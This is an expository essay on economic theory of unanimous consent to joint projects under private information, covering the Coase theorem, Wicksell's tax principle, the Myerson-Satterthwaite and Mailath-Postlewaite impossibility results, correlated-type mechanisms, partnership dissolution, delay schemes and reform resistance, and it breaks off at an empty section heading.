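# Unanimous Consent to Joint Projects When Payoffs Are Private Information

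## What does it mean for a joint project to need everyone's consent?

Some joint projects go ahead only if every party agrees. Two companies, for example, form a joint venture only when both sign. *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (2014) notes that under the US Trust Indenture Act of 1939, a borrower can restructure its outstanding debt only if all the creditors agree. This rule is called unanimous consent, or unanimity, and it gives each party a veto.

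Three branches of economic theory study the unanimity rule: game theory (how people choose when the result also depends on what others choose), mechanism design (how to build rules for people who know things the rule-maker does not) and social choice (how a group turns its members' preferences into one decision). The rule would be easy to analyze if everyone knew what the project was worth to each party. Usually, though, each party knows something about its own gains and losses that the others can only guess at, and sometimes one party also controls the evidence that the rest rely on. As a result, the group can reject good projects or approve bad ones.

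### The basic model

Each of n parties says yes or no to a single project. If all say yes, they launch it. Otherwise, the status quo remains and every party's payoff is zero.

Each party's payoff is its gain or loss from the project compared with what it would have had anyway, so a status quo payoff of zero does not mean that the party has nothing. A firm that expects to earn 10 million alone and 12 million inside a joint venture has a payoff of +2 million from the venture. If it would earn only 9 million inside, its payoff is −1 million.

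Li and Xu, in *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent*, study the smallest version, with two parties. In one of their cases, a chief executive wants to launch a business plan and needs her board to agree. Nobody yet knows how profitable the plan will be. Its profitability is the state, an unknown fact on which the payoffs depend. The chief executive also doesn't know the minimum profit that the board thinks would justify the investment. That minimum is the board's type, which is what a party privately knows about its own preferences or payoff. The chief executive may commission a consulting report to persuade the board, which makes her the promoter, the party who gathers or designs the evidence. In this case she also holds a veto, since she can decline to propose the plan. *Going Public* (2026) extends the model to a promoter facing n others, at least k of whom must accept her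 proposal. Unanimity is the case where k equals n.

*The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), gives an example with more parties. Many owners hold drilling rights to the same oil pool, and each owner's drilling imposes costs on the rest, so a joint limit on drilling could benefit them all. But an owner with more modern equipment than the neighbors may favor joint control in general and still vote against the quotas that suit the majority. The state here might be the amount of oil in the pool, and an owner's type might be that owner's cost of pumping it.

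### What the parties would do if nothing were hidden

Suppose first that everyone knows all the payoffs and that the parties cannot pay each other. Each party then says yes if it does not lose, and the project goes ahead exactly when nobody loses. (A party with a payoff of exactly zero says yes by convention.) This standard is demanding, since a project worth +100 to one party and −1 to another fails.

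If the parties can pay one another, the party that gains 100 can offer the other 10 for its consent, and both come out ahead. In general, let v₁, v₂, …, vₙ be the parties' payoffs before any payments. Payments among the parties add up to zero, so they cannot change the total. If the total is negative, at least one party ends up below zero whatever the payments, and vetoes the project. If the total is positive, payments can give every party an equal share of it, so all of them consent. With payments, full information and unobstructed bargaining, the parties therefore launch the project whenever v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ is positive.

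The economist Ronald Coase gave this reasoning its classic form in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), using the example of a farmer and a cattle-raiser on neighboring land. The farmer clears $2 by spending $10 to grow a crop worth $12 on a certain tract. The cattle destroy $3 worth of the crop, which the cattle-raiser must reimburse. Leaving the tract unplanted can be treated as a joint project that would save the cattle-raiser $3 and cost the farmer $2. The farmer refuses without a payment, but both would accept any payment between $2 and $3, with the amount depending on how well each bargains. If the law did not make the cattle-raiser liable, the farmer would lose $1 by planting and would leave the tract idle without being asked. The law therefore affects how much money each party ends up with, but not how the land is used.

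Under the Coase theorem, as Medema (2020) states it in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, rational people who can transact at no cost will put resources to efficient use however the law first distributes the rights. A veto is one such right, so if the theorem held in practice, giving one to every party would not reduce the group's total value and would affect only who pays whom.

Coase did not think the frictionless benchmark held in practice. He thought the costs of finding out whom to deal with, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that the other side keeps to it were often high enough to prevent deals that would otherwise happen. Medema calls the frictionless bargain a convenient fiction in Coase's argument, and records that critics have dismissed the theorem as a tautology. The criticism has some merit, because anything that stops a worthwhile bargain can be called a transaction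 cost. It is more useful to name the obstacle and work out how much damage it does. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, do this for hidden values and find that the benchmark can fail badly in large groups even when payments are possible.

A bargain also has to hold after the parties make it. *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers* (2026) studies a consensus rule of the same kind, under which the group gets a default outcome unless every member ranks the same alternative first. In one of its worked examples, payments lead every member to vote for the same alternative, and no subgroup can then do better by changing its votes and payments.

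### Why people have wanted the rule

The oldest argument in this literature concerns taxes. In *A New Principle of Just Taxation*, first published in German in 1896, the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell (1958) proposed a method that he said would make taxation as just as possible. Parliament should vote on each public expenditure together with the taxes to pay for it, and should pass them only with unanimous or nearly unanimous approval.

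Adjusting tax shares can serve the same purpose as side payments. Suppose a bridge costs 90 and is worth 60, 40 and 20 to three groups. If each pays 30, the third group loses 10 and votes no. If they pay 45, 30 and 15 instead, all three gain. Wicksell held that if an expenditure is worth more than it costs, there must be, at least in theory, a way to divide the cost that everyone could approve. He went further and took the failure to find such a division as "a posteriori, and the sole possible, proof" that the expenditure was not worth its cost (quoted in Thomas 2023, *Knut Wicksell*).

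The first half follows from the arithmetic of the benchmark with payments. The second half requires a much stronger assumption, that the parties find the division whenever it exists. A group that values the bridge at 40 may say 20 in the hope of a smaller bill. If enough groups do that, the vote fails even though the bridge was worth building, so a failed vote doesn't show whether a bridge is worth its cost.

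According to Thomas, Wicksell would have accepted approximate unanimity, and he counted obstruction by a minority with a veto among the sources of political injustice. Sweden offered a precedent, since farmers with no other voice in parliament could once veto new taxes. Wicksell expected the state to take on more under such a rule, because people would stop fighting useful public institutions once they knew that nobody could charge them more than they had agreed to.

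Buchanan, who according to Econlib translated Wicksell's essay into English, studied the question with Tullock from the viewpoint of a person choosing a voting rule. Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* weighs two costs against each other. The first is the external cost, the harm a person can expect from decisions that others push through. It is highest when any single member can act for the whole group. In their example, anyone in a town may order repairs to their own street at the taxpayers' expense, so the town spends far too much on streets. This cost falls as more people must agree, and it reaches zero under unanimity because nobody consents to being harmed.

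The other is the cost of reaching a decision, which rises steeply as the rule nears unanimity. Under majority rule, the group can replace a member who asks for too much. When everyone must agree, no one can be replaced, so each member can hold out for the entire gain. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, the chapter that follows up this point, the parties hide what they really want in order to get a larger share. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of towns that let a fifth of the nearby property owners block a zoning change. Getting the consent of four-fifths is much easier than getting everyone's.

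The best rule for this person is the one with the lowest sum of the two costs. That rule may be close to unanimity when a decision could severely harm someone, as when a town changes what people may build on their land. For most of what governments do, they expected a lower threshold to be best. If reaching decisions cost nothing, unanimity would always be best.

Two features of their accounting matter for the basic model. First, they count "the opportunity costs of bargains that are never made" as part of the cost of reaching decisions, so that cost includes good projects lost to a veto. Second, the external cost falls to zero only for a party that knows what it is agreeing to, because a party that consents on poor or slanted evidence can still lose.

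Rae (1975) rejects the ideal of universal consent. He argues that political decisions unavoidably expose people to some authority of others, and that a universal right of consent is logically impossible. Setting the status quo to zero can obscure this. A household beside a smoking factory gets a payoff of "zero" when somebody vetoes the clean-up, even though it never consented to the smoke. The worry is slight for a joint venture between two firms that can each walk away, but not for a state.

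### When one party's knowledge matters to another

The effect of private information on the vote depends on whose payoff the information concerns. With private values, a party's payoff does not depend on what the others know. For example, a firm deciding on a joint venture may know exactly what its engineers would earn it on other work, and nothing its partner knows would change that figure. Payoffs are interdependent when the others have information that bears on one's own payoff. An owner who has drilled a test well on one side of an oil field, for instance, has information relevant to every owner's payoff.

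Bayes' rule is the right way to revise a belief given such evidence. Suppose half of all fields like this one are rich, and that a test well strikes oil in 80 percent of rich fields and 20 percent of poor ones. Out of 100 fields, the 50 rich ones give 40 strikes and the 50 poor ones give 10. Since 40 of the 50 strikes come from rich fields, a strike raises the chance that the field is rich from 50 to 80 percent.

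When payoffs are interdependent, a vote can reveal the same kind of information. A party is pivotal when its vote can change the outcome, which under unanimity happens exactly when all the others vote yes. Suppose a joint plan is worth +1 to an owner if the field is rich and −2 if it is poor. At even odds, the owner expects to lose 0.5. But suppose the only other owner has a test well and votes yes only after a strike. The first owner's vote then matters only if there was a strike, which raises the chance of a rich field to 0.8 and the plan's expected value to 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = +0.4. The first owner should therefore vote yes, even though the plan looks bad on the evidence in hand. In other cases the others' consent is bad news about the plan, and a party should reject a plan that looks good.

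The owner with the well could also announce the result. If the announcement costs nothing and nobody can check it, it is cheap talk, and the listener has to consider what the speaker stands to gain. A promoter is easier to believe if she can commit, meaning bind herself in advance. She might commit to a test (a procedure that turns the state into a signal such as pass or fail), to reporting the result truthfully, or to both. Li and Xu's promoter can commit only to the test. Everyone sees which test she has chosen, but only she sees the result, and she may lie about it.

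### Honest votes and expensive vetoes

With private values and no payments, a party needs to know only its own payoff to decide how to vote. If another party votes no, the project fails however this party votes. If all the others vote yes, its vote decides whether it gets its payoff or zero, so it does best to vote yes if its payoff is positive and no if it is negative. An honest vote is therefore never worse than a dishonest one, whatever the others do, and is sometimes better. Game theorists call such a vote weakly dominant. Because no party gains by misreporting what it knows, the procedure is incentive compatible.

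When a project needs everyone's consent, each party can easily see that it should answer honestly. A party that would lose from the project can guarantee the status quo by saying no. If it would gain, the worst result of saying yes is the status quo, which is also the best it could get by saying no. *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (2016) shows that unanimity is the only supermajority rule for choosing between two outcomes that makes honesty this obvious. Under the other supermajority rules, honesty is still the best policy, but this is harder to see because a supporter can imagine saying yes and the project failing, or saying no and the others passing it.

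The word "weakly" matters because if everyone expects everyone else to say no, nobody loses anything by also saying no, and a project that would benefit all of them is rejected. Theorists usually set this outcome aside because it requires people to vote against their own interest just because their vote seems not to matter.

Secrecy by itself does not distort the vote, because the parties launch the same projects they would if every payoff were public and they could not pay one another. No project that harms anyone passes, so the only possible mistake is rejecting a worthwhile project.

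Those mistakes can greatly reduce the parties' expected gains. If each party's payoff is independent of the others' and equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 3, the average payoff is +1 and each party gains with probability 3/4. All n parties gain with probability (3/4)ⁿ, which is 0.56 for two parties and 0.056 for ten. When a project passes, every payoff lies between 0 and 3 and averages 1.5, so each party's expected payoff before anyone knows the values is 1.5 × (3/4)ⁿ. The table compares this with costless bargaining under full information, where the parties launch every project with a positive total payoff.

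| Parties | Chance of a launch, no payments | Chance that the total is positive | Expected payoff per party, no payments | Expected payoff per party, costless bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.875 | 0.84 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.975 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.056 | 0.998 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

As the group grows, the project is almost certain to be voted down, even though it is also almost certain to be worth doing. Ten parties miss out on more than nine-tenths of the possible gains, although all of them vote honestly. This happens mainly because there are more independent chances for somebody to lose, rather than because there are more parties. If all ten had the same payoff, the project would pass three times in four, just as it would with one party deciding alone.

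With two parties, requiring everyone's consent blocks the projects where one side's gain outweighs the other's loss, which happens 5 times in 16. If one party would gain 2.5 and the other would lose 0.5, a payment of 1 from the first to the second would leave both better off. But once money is on offer, the party that would lose has a reason to exaggerate its loss. Piazolo and Vanberg (2021), in *Legislative bargaining with private information*, find that parties vote honestly when their bargaining game has only one vote, accepting an offer exactly when it covers what they would get if talks broke down. When a second offer may follow a failed first one, a party that would accept a small offer can gain by voting no and passing for one that needs a large offer.

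## Can side payments save a project that someone would veto?

In the earlier example, one party would gain 2.5 from a project and the other would lose 0.5. Suppose they adopt a rule that sounds fair. Each reports its payoff, they launch the project if the reports add up to more than zero, and one pays the other so that each ends up with half of the reported total. If both are honest, the total is 2, the gainer pays the other 1.5, and each ends up with 1.

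Now suppose the loser reports a loss of 1.5. The reported total falls to 1, so the gainer has to pay 2 to leave each side with an apparent gain of 0.5, and the loser actually gains 1.5. The gainer can likewise report a gain of only 1.5, which cuts its payment to 1. If both misreport, the reported total is zero and they abandon a project worth 2.

Under this rule, a party gains half a unit for each unit it exaggerates, as long as the deal still goes through. Since neither party knows the other's payoff, neither knows how much it can exaggerate safely, and sometimes they will exaggerate so much that the deal fails.

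A cleverer rule might do better. There are too many possible bargaining procedures to check one by one, so Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, use an argument called the revelation principle. For any bargaining game, we can imagine a mediator who asks each party for its type, works out what that type would have done in the game, and carries out the result. If a party could gain by lying to this mediator, it could have gained in the original game by acting as a different type would, so it wasn't playing its best strategy there. A mediator can therefore reach any result that bargaining can, with every party reporting honestly.

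The mediator's scheme must satisfy three constraints. It must be incentive compatible, so that honesty is each party's best choice when the others are honest. It must also satisfy the participation constraint, which means that no type of any party expects to do worse than with no project. Kim (2022), in *Neutral public good mechanisms*, writes out this constraint for two players who must share the cost of a project that either can refuse. Finally, the payments must add up to zero, because nobody outside the group contributes money.

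Dropping either the second or the third constraint makes the problem easy. Myerson and Satterthwaite credit d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet with schemes that keep reports honest, need no outside money and always lead to the efficient decision. Under these schemes, however, a party that already knows its type may expect to lose. If an outsider would cover any shortfall, the mediator could pay each party the sum of everyone else's reported payoffs whenever the project goes ahead. Each party's payoff, including this payment, would then equal the group's total, so it would want the project to go ahead exactly when that total is positive and would have no reason to lie.

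### Two parties

Myerson and Satterthwaite study a seller with one object and a buyer who might want it. A sale is a joint project. Before any payment, the buyer gains the object's value to her, v, and the seller loses his cost of giving it up, c. In their standard example, v and c are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A sale is worth making whenever v exceeds c, which happens half the time. If the two made every such sale, their joint gain would average 1/6, counting no sale as zero.

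The buyer and seller could make every one of those sales if an outsider subsidized them. The buyer pays the seller's reported cost, and the seller receives the buyer's reported value. Neither person's report affects the price they face, so neither gains by lying. But the outsider has to contribute v − c at every sale, which is the entire gain, an average of 1/6 per pair. He can't recover the money through an entry fee, because a buyer who values the object at 0 or a seller whose cost is 1 expects to gain nothing and would refuse to pay it. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no other efficient scheme needs a smaller subsidy.

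Without a subsidy, then, some worthwhile sales must fail. This holds whenever the buyer's possible values overlap with the seller's possible costs and every value and cost in its range can occur. Segal and Whinston, in *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining*, reach the same conclusion with a shorter argument. For each party to be honest in every case, it must receive its full marginal contribution, which is what the group's total would lose without it. A sale needs both the buyer and the seller, so each one's contribution is the whole gain. Paying both of them that amount would take twice the gain, which the sale alone cannot fund.

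In the standard example, the best feasible scheme leads to a sale only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. This happens with probability ½ × (3/4)² = 9/32, or about 0.28, compared with 0.5 under full information. Because the lost sales are the least valuable ones, the expected gain falls only from 1/6 to 9/64. The parties therefore keep 84 percent of the available gain while making 56 percent of the worthwhile sales.

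In one simple bargaining game, a buyer and a seller name prices at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. Chatterjee and Samuelson showed that in equilibrium a seller with cost c asks for ⅔c + ¼ and a buyer with value v offers ⅔v + 1/12. A seller with a cost of 0.4 therefore asks for 0.52 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers 0.48, so they don't trade, even though trading would produce a gain of 0.2. By Myerson and Satterthwaite's result, no other procedure would do better on average.

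The impossibility has exceptions. If everyone knows that the object costs the seller at most 1 and is worth at least 2 to the buyer, a fixed price of 1.5 always works, because both parties already know that the sale is worthwhile. Myerson and Satterthwaite also describe a seller whose cost is either 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale in this case. But if every cost between 1 and 4 and every value between 0 and 3 has even a small chance of occurring, full efficiency is impossible.

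The same method applies to the two parties with independent payoffs spread evenly between −1 and 3. Under the best scheme with payments, they launch the project when their total payoff exceeds about 1.44, which happens with probability 0.63, and each expects 0.95. Each would expect 0.84 from a simple vote and 1.04 from costless bargaining, so side payments close about half of the gap between the two.

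### Many parties

Mailath and Postlewaite show that this gets much worse in larger groups. If the parties' types are independent, then under very mild conditions the probability that they launch an efficient project goes to zero as their number grows, whatever bargaining procedure they use. Here is a proof for the simplest case. Each of n parties has a payoff v between a and b, independent of the others' payoffs. F(v) is the probability that a payoff is below v, and f(v) is the density of payoffs, which is positive between a and b. We assume a is negative, so any party might lose from the project.

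1. Let P(v) be the chance of a launch for a party that has payoff v and reports it honestly, and let U(v) be that party's expected payoff, payments included. A party with a slightly higher payoff, v + ε, could report v instead. It would get the same payments and the same chance of a launch, and would enjoy ε more whenever the project went ahead. To keep it honest, the scheme must give it at least U(v) + εP(v). A party with v that considers reporting v + ε supplies the matching upper limit. Together these give U(v) = U(a) + ∫P(x)dx, with the integral running from a to v.

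2. Averaging over all the payoffs the party might have, and integrating by parts, its expected payoff is U(a) plus the average of P(v) × (1 − F(v))/f(v). The second term is the party's information rent, the amount it gets because only it knows its own payoff.

3. Now add up over all n parties. The payments cancel, so the parties' expected payoffs must add up to the expected total value of the projects they launch. Let p be 1 if they launch and 0 if they don't. Subtracting the information rents leaves

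   U₁(a) + … + Uₙ(a) = E[p × (ψ(v₁) + … + ψ(vₙ))], where ψ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v).

The function ψ is the virtual value, the party's payoff minus the rent its type requires. The participation constraint keeps the left side from being negative, so the right side cannot be negative either.

4. The average of (1 − F)/f is ∫(1 − F(v))dv, since averaging multiplies by f and cancels the denominator. That integral also equals the average payoff minus a. The virtual value therefore has mean a, the lowest possible payoff.

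5. By the law of large numbers, the average virtual value in a large group, ψ̄, is almost always close to a, which is negative. Step 3 requires E[pψ̄] ≥ 0, and writing ψ̄ as a + (ψ̄ − a) turns this into

   probability of a launch ≤ E|ψ̄ − a| / |a|.

   The right side goes to zero as n grows.

In Step 4, if the parties were going to launch the project whatever anyone reported, each would report a and claim compensation accordingly. The mediator could count on collecting only a from each party, which means paying everyone because a is negative.

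For payoffs spread evenly between −1 and 3, (1 − F)/f equals 3 − v, so the virtual value is 2v − 3. Its mean is 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, which matches the lowest payoff, as it should. Under the constraint in step 3, the projects the parties launch must therefore be worth at least 1.5 per party on average. But the average payoff across a large group is almost always close to 1. With 100 parties, its standard deviation is about 0.115, so an average of 1.5 is more than four standard deviations above the mean.

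| Parties | Chance of a launch, no payments | Chance of a launch, best scheme with payments | Chance that the total is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.975 |
| 10 | 0.056 | 0.21 | 0.998 |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.00002 | 1.000 |

Side payments help considerably in groups of moderate size. With ten parties, they nearly quadruple the chance of a launch and raise the expected payoff per party from 0.08 to 0.32. But full information would give each of the ten about 1.00, so most of the value is still lost. With 100 parties, practically all of it is lost. The project's total value averages n for n parties, so larger groups forgo more in total.

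In a large group, each party's report has too little influence on whether the project launches, even though every party has a veto. A party can stop the project by rejecting the whole scheme, but a party that reports a loss of 1 is only asking for compensation, and one more claim hardly changes the chance of a launch. So every party makes the claim, including those that would gain 3, and there isn't enough money to pay them all.

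Mailath and Postlewaite also give an example in which the probability of launching the project goes to zero even though it is common knowledge that launching is efficient. The parties can all know that the project is worthwhile without knowing who needs compensation. If the lowest possible payoffs added up to at least zero, fixed payments could bring even the worst-off types up to zero, and nobody would need to report anything. With independent payoffs, the total is certain to be positive only when that condition holds, so an example like theirs has to relax some assumption of the proof above, for instance by linking the parties' payoffs.

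Adding participants has the opposite effect in a market. Gresik and Satterthwaite (1989), in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*, show that some trading mechanisms become more efficient as buyers and sellers are added. With uniformly distributed values and six traders on each side, the market achieves more than 99 percent of the possible gains. Segal and Whinston trace the difference to marginal contributions. In a large market, a buyer adds only the difference between her value and the going price, since someone else would have bought the unit. All traders can therefore receive their full contributions without creating a deficit. When a shared project goes to everybody or nobody, and no single party's value decides whether it is worthwhile, each party's contribution is its whole value. Paying that out leaves nothing to cover the cost or compensate those who lose.

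### When one party's payoff is a clue to another's

The proof relies heavily on independence, which is often unrealistic. If a new road is worth a lot to one household, it is probably worth a lot to the neighbors. Neeman (2004), in *The relevance of private information in mechanism design*, explains how a mediator could exploit this correlation.

Two parties consider a shared project that costs 0.9. It is worth either 0 or 1 to each of them, with equal probability, so they should build it if at least one of them values it at 1. If the two values are independent, no voluntary scheme builds it every time it is worthwhile, because a party with a high value is tempted to claim a low one and let the other pay. Now suppose the two values match with probability 2/3. Neeman starts from a scheme that keeps both parties honest and covers the cost on average. Under this scheme, a high-value party expects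 to gain 0.57, but a low-value party expects to lose 0.17 and would refuse to take part.

The mediator fixes this by adding a bet on the other party's report. Each party receives 0.9 if the other reports a low value and pays 1.3 if the other reports a high one. A low-value party thinks the other is probably low too, so it expects to gain ⅔ × 0.9 − ⅓ × 1.3 = 0.17 from the bet. A high-value party expects to lose 0.57. With the bet included, both types expect a total payoff of exactly zero, so they are willing to take part but gain nothing from their private information. A party's own report doesn't affect its bet, so honesty is still optimal, and they build the project whenever it is worth building.

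Few people would expect to see this in practice. Neeman collects several objections from earlier work. The parties must be nearly indifferent to risk and able to pay if they lose the bet. As the link between their values weakens, the stakes must grow without limit. And because each party's payment depends heavily on what the other reports, they have a strong reason to collude.

Neeman's own, more basic criticism is that the bets work only because a party's beliefs about the others reveal what it wants. Suppose that some parties value the project at 0 but, like the high-value parties, think the other one probably values it at 1. For example, a cyclist might expect all the neighbors to want the road. No bet on the neighbors' reports can separate this cyclist from a motorist who holds the same beliefs. Once the mediator knows what everyone believes, the remaining uncertainty about what they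 want is independent across parties, so the earlier argument applies again. Neeman proves that under this assumption the probability of a launch goes to zero as the group grows, even when types are highly correlated.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, in the two-party example, the loss shrinks toward zero as the cyclists become rarer, so a nearly perfect link between beliefs and values is nearly as good as a perfect one. Second, the proof gives a very slow decline, proportional to n to the power −1/12, so the group must grow about 4,000-fold for that factor to halve. According to Neeman, with independent types, Mailath and Postlewaite's rate was n to the power −1/4, and Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky later found n to the power −1/2.

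Theorists have also argued about which case is typical. Neeman cites work by Bergemann and Morris showing that a tiny change to any model can produce one in which beliefs do not determine preferences. Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, cites later work finding that the models in which the bets succeed form a large set in a topological sense. The two findings are compatible, and neither measures how often people with the same beliefs about their neighbors want different things. Hellwig also remarks that the bets tend to fail if the mediator is slightly wrong about what the parties believe. This seems more relevant to practice, since it is hard to see how a mediator would know those beliefs so precisely.

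In Hellwig's own model, the parties' values are correlated because an unobserved shock, such as the state of the economy, shifts the value of a public project for everyone. Given the shock, their values are independent. A large group without a common shock can predict its average value almost exactly and hardly needs to ask anyone whether a project is worthwhile, but when there is a common shock, the group has to find out from its members how large it was.

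Hellwig constructs a scheme that gets people to report their values honestly, makes the efficient decision and always raises exactly the project's cost. In the limit of a very large population, a much simpler scheme also works, in which people share the cost equally and build the project if the average reported value exceeds the cost per head. No single report can change the outcome, so nobody gains by lying. But people with low values would refuse to join either scheme once they know their values, and if the mediator must respect those refusals, the budget no longer balances. For many versions of the model, the mediator could use bets to satisfy the participation constraint while balancing the budget on average. When Hellwig wrote, it was not known whether the mediator could balance it every time.

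A shock that everyone can see is simpler to analyze because the five-step proof applies separately to each size of shock. In a large group, the project fails whenever some parties could still lose from it. But if the status quo worsens enough to raise every payoff by 1.5, the range from −1 to 3 becomes 0.5 to 4.5, and everyone consents without payments.

### Changing what happens after a refusal

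The participation constraint requires that each party expects to do at least as well under the scheme as by refusing it. So far, a refusal has meant no project. Some of the most encouraging results in this literature come from changing what happens after a refusal.

In *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) ask which partner should buy out the others when a partnership breaks up. Myerson and Satterthwaite's seller and buyer are the extreme case of two partners, one owning 100 percent and the other nothing. Cramton and his coauthors prove that when partners' values for the asset are independent draws from the same distribution, partners with equal shares can always settle efficiently without outside money, but a sole owner and a group of potential buyers never can. Two partners with uniformly distributed values can settle efficiently as long as neither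 owns more than about 79 percent.

Equal ownership works because a partner with a middling value doesn't know whether she will buy or sell, whereas a sole owner can only sell and so always wants to overstate her value. If the partner overstates her value, she may have to buy at a high price, and if she understates it, she may have to sell at a low one. She has nothing to gain by lying, so the mediator doesn't need to pay her to be honest.

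Suppose two equal partners, with values between 0 and 1, each submit a bid for the whole asset. The higher bidder gets it and pays the other the difference between the two bids. In equilibrium, each bids half the square of her value. If the values are 0.8 and 0.4, the bids are 0.32 and 0.08, and the winner pays 0.24. Both gain, because the half share that changes hands is worth 0.20 to the loser and 0.40 to the winner. If the loser's value were 0.7 instead, she would receive only 0.075 for a half share worth 0.35 to her. The participation constraint guarantees that a partner expects to gain when she agrees to bid, but she can still end up worse off.

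The US Federal Communications Commission once proposed to assign cellular-telephone licenses by lottery. Cramton and colleagues point out that a lottery replaces many equal claims with a single owner, the one arrangement that resale cannot fix. The applicants would have done better to pool their chances and bid among themselves.

Ownership has a more complicated effect when there are two assets. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, find that efficient trade is possible if each party owns one asset and the assets are worth more together, or if one party owns both and they are worth less together than separately. When each party owns one, both are willing to pay a lot to complete the pair. When one party owns both, that owner may be better off without one of them, because the model allows holding an asset to carry costs, such as a patent's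 maintenance fees. They find that efficient trade is impossible if the two ownership arrangements are swapped.

A yes-or-no project can't be divided into shares, but a lottery can decide whether it goes ahead when a party refuses to negotiate. Segal and Whinston (2011), in *A simple status quo that ensures participation (with application to efficient bargaining)*, show that every party is willing to join a scheme if refusing it leads to a random decision with the same odds as the scheme. For the ten parties with payoffs between −1 and 3, launching is efficient with probability 0.998, so the project would go ahead with that probability if anyone refused to negotiate. Everyone would then agree to negotiate, but a party that stands to lose 1 could no longer prevent the loss.

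Grüner, in *Public Goods, Participation Constraints and Democracy*, similarly changes the default, but to a more familiar one. If a veto leads to a majority vote with equal cost shares instead of no project, an efficient scheme that everyone accepts may exist. This is a good argument for bargaining with a majority vote as the default, but it doesn't defend unanimity, since a party outvoted in the default has lost the protection of a veto.

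Another option is a liability rule, which lets one party go ahead without the other's consent if it pays damages. Segal and Whinston find that for two parties, the rule that needs the smallest subsidy sets damages equal to the victim's expected harm. When both values are uniform between 0 and 1, the subsidy falls from 1/6 under outright ownership to 1/24. The rule still isn't fully efficient, because the victim's actual harm may be above or below the average. If no subsidy is available, setting damages close to 0 or 1 leaves the parties worse off than giving one of them outright ownership.

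These defaults matter because the parties already know their types when they decide whether to take part. Everyone would accept Hellwig's balanced scheme before learning their values, but oil-field owners who start bargaining only after drilling are too late to agree at that stage. Kim notes that even parties who agree early may want to renegotiate once they learn their types.

### Waiting instead of paying

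A mediator can also discourage exaggeration by making it delay the project. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2023), in *Bargaining Under Incomplete Information with the Help of Delay*, let the parties choose both whether and when to launch a project. Payments still compensate the losers, and everyone receives an equal share of the total payoff. But the smaller the reported total, the longer they all wait.

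Let S be the total of the reported payoffs, S_max the largest total possible, and N the number of parties. The parties delay the project until only a fraction (S/S_max)^(N−1) of its value remains. This exponent keeps them honest. A party that understates its payoff by a small amount receives that much more in compensation but loses 1/N of that amount because the total is smaller. It therefore gains (N − 1)/N of the understatement, but loses exactly as much from the extra delay.

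Under this scheme, the parties eventually launch every project with a positive total, and no party ever ends up below zero. Honesty is optimal whatever the others report, so the mediator doesn't need to know anyone's beliefs. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk prove that this is the only scheme that meets a list of reasonable requirements, including that the timing depend only on the total.

The parties never reject a good project, but waiting destroys much of its value. In the buyer and seller example, the expected gain is 1/12, half of what full information would allow and well below the 9/64 from the best scheme without delay. Two parties with payoffs between −1 and 3 would expect 0.55 each, less than the 0.84 they get from a simple vote without payments. If each year of delay reduces a project's value by 5 percent, two parties whose payoffs total 2 out of a possible 6 wait 21 years. Ten parties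 whose payoffs total 10 out of a possible 30 wait 193 years and lose nearly all the project's value.

The parties also have to stick to the schedule. Once the last of them has revealed its payoff, they all know that the project is worthwhile, and they could all gain by launching it immediately. But if they expected to launch early, they would have had no reason to report honestly. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk describe a game of alternating offers in which the parties wait even without a binding commitment. They wait because if anyone proposes to launch sooner, the others split the entire gain among themselves and leave that party with nothing.

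## Why would parties reject a project that each expects to gain from?

So far, every party has known its own payoff. But before a merger or a trade agreement, people may know that most of them will gain without knowing which ones.

Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, show that uncertainty about who will gain can defeat a reform under majority rule even if nobody has private information. In their example, a trade reform would make 60 percent of voters better off by 0.2 each and the other 40 percent worse off by 0.2 each. But 60 percent of voters work in the sector that the reform hurts. A third of these workers would gain because they would do well in the other sector, but nobody knows in advance which ones. Each therefore expects ⅓ × 0.2 − ⅔ × 0.2 = −0.067 and votes no, so the reform fails even though most voters would gain from it.

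Uncertainty can also lead voters to accept a reform that most of them will lose from. In Fernandez and Rodrik's second example, 30 percent of voters would gain 0.3 and 70 percent would lose 0.067. Nine-tenths of voters start in the sector that the reform hurts, but each of them expects to gain 0.015, so everyone votes yes. Fernandez and Rodrik argue that uncertainty still favors the status quo over time. If a reform passes, voters find out who lost and can repeal it, but if they reject it, they never find out who would have gained and will reject it again. They think this may explain why businesses in South Korea, Chile and Turkey opposed trade reforms that authoritarian governments then imposed, and later became their strongest defenders.

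The bias isn't general, though. In a 2004 comment also titled *Resistance to Reform*, Ciccone points out that some workers in Fernandez and Rodrik's own model would vote against the reform if they knew what switching sectors would cost them. If they find out only after paying part of that cost, they switch anyway and then vote to keep the reform. He also notes that if all voters are equally uncertain, they pass a reform exactly when its total payoff is positive.

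The second point also applies to unanimity. If all the parties face the same odds, they all expect the same payoff, so they all consent whenever the total is positive. Shared ignorance makes unanimous agreement easier, which is a reason to seek it early. The voters who block the reform in the first example expect to lose from it, so their case doesn't explain why parties would reject a project they expect to gain from. That requires another reason, such as a suspicion that the others know more than they do.

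### Three voters and one loser

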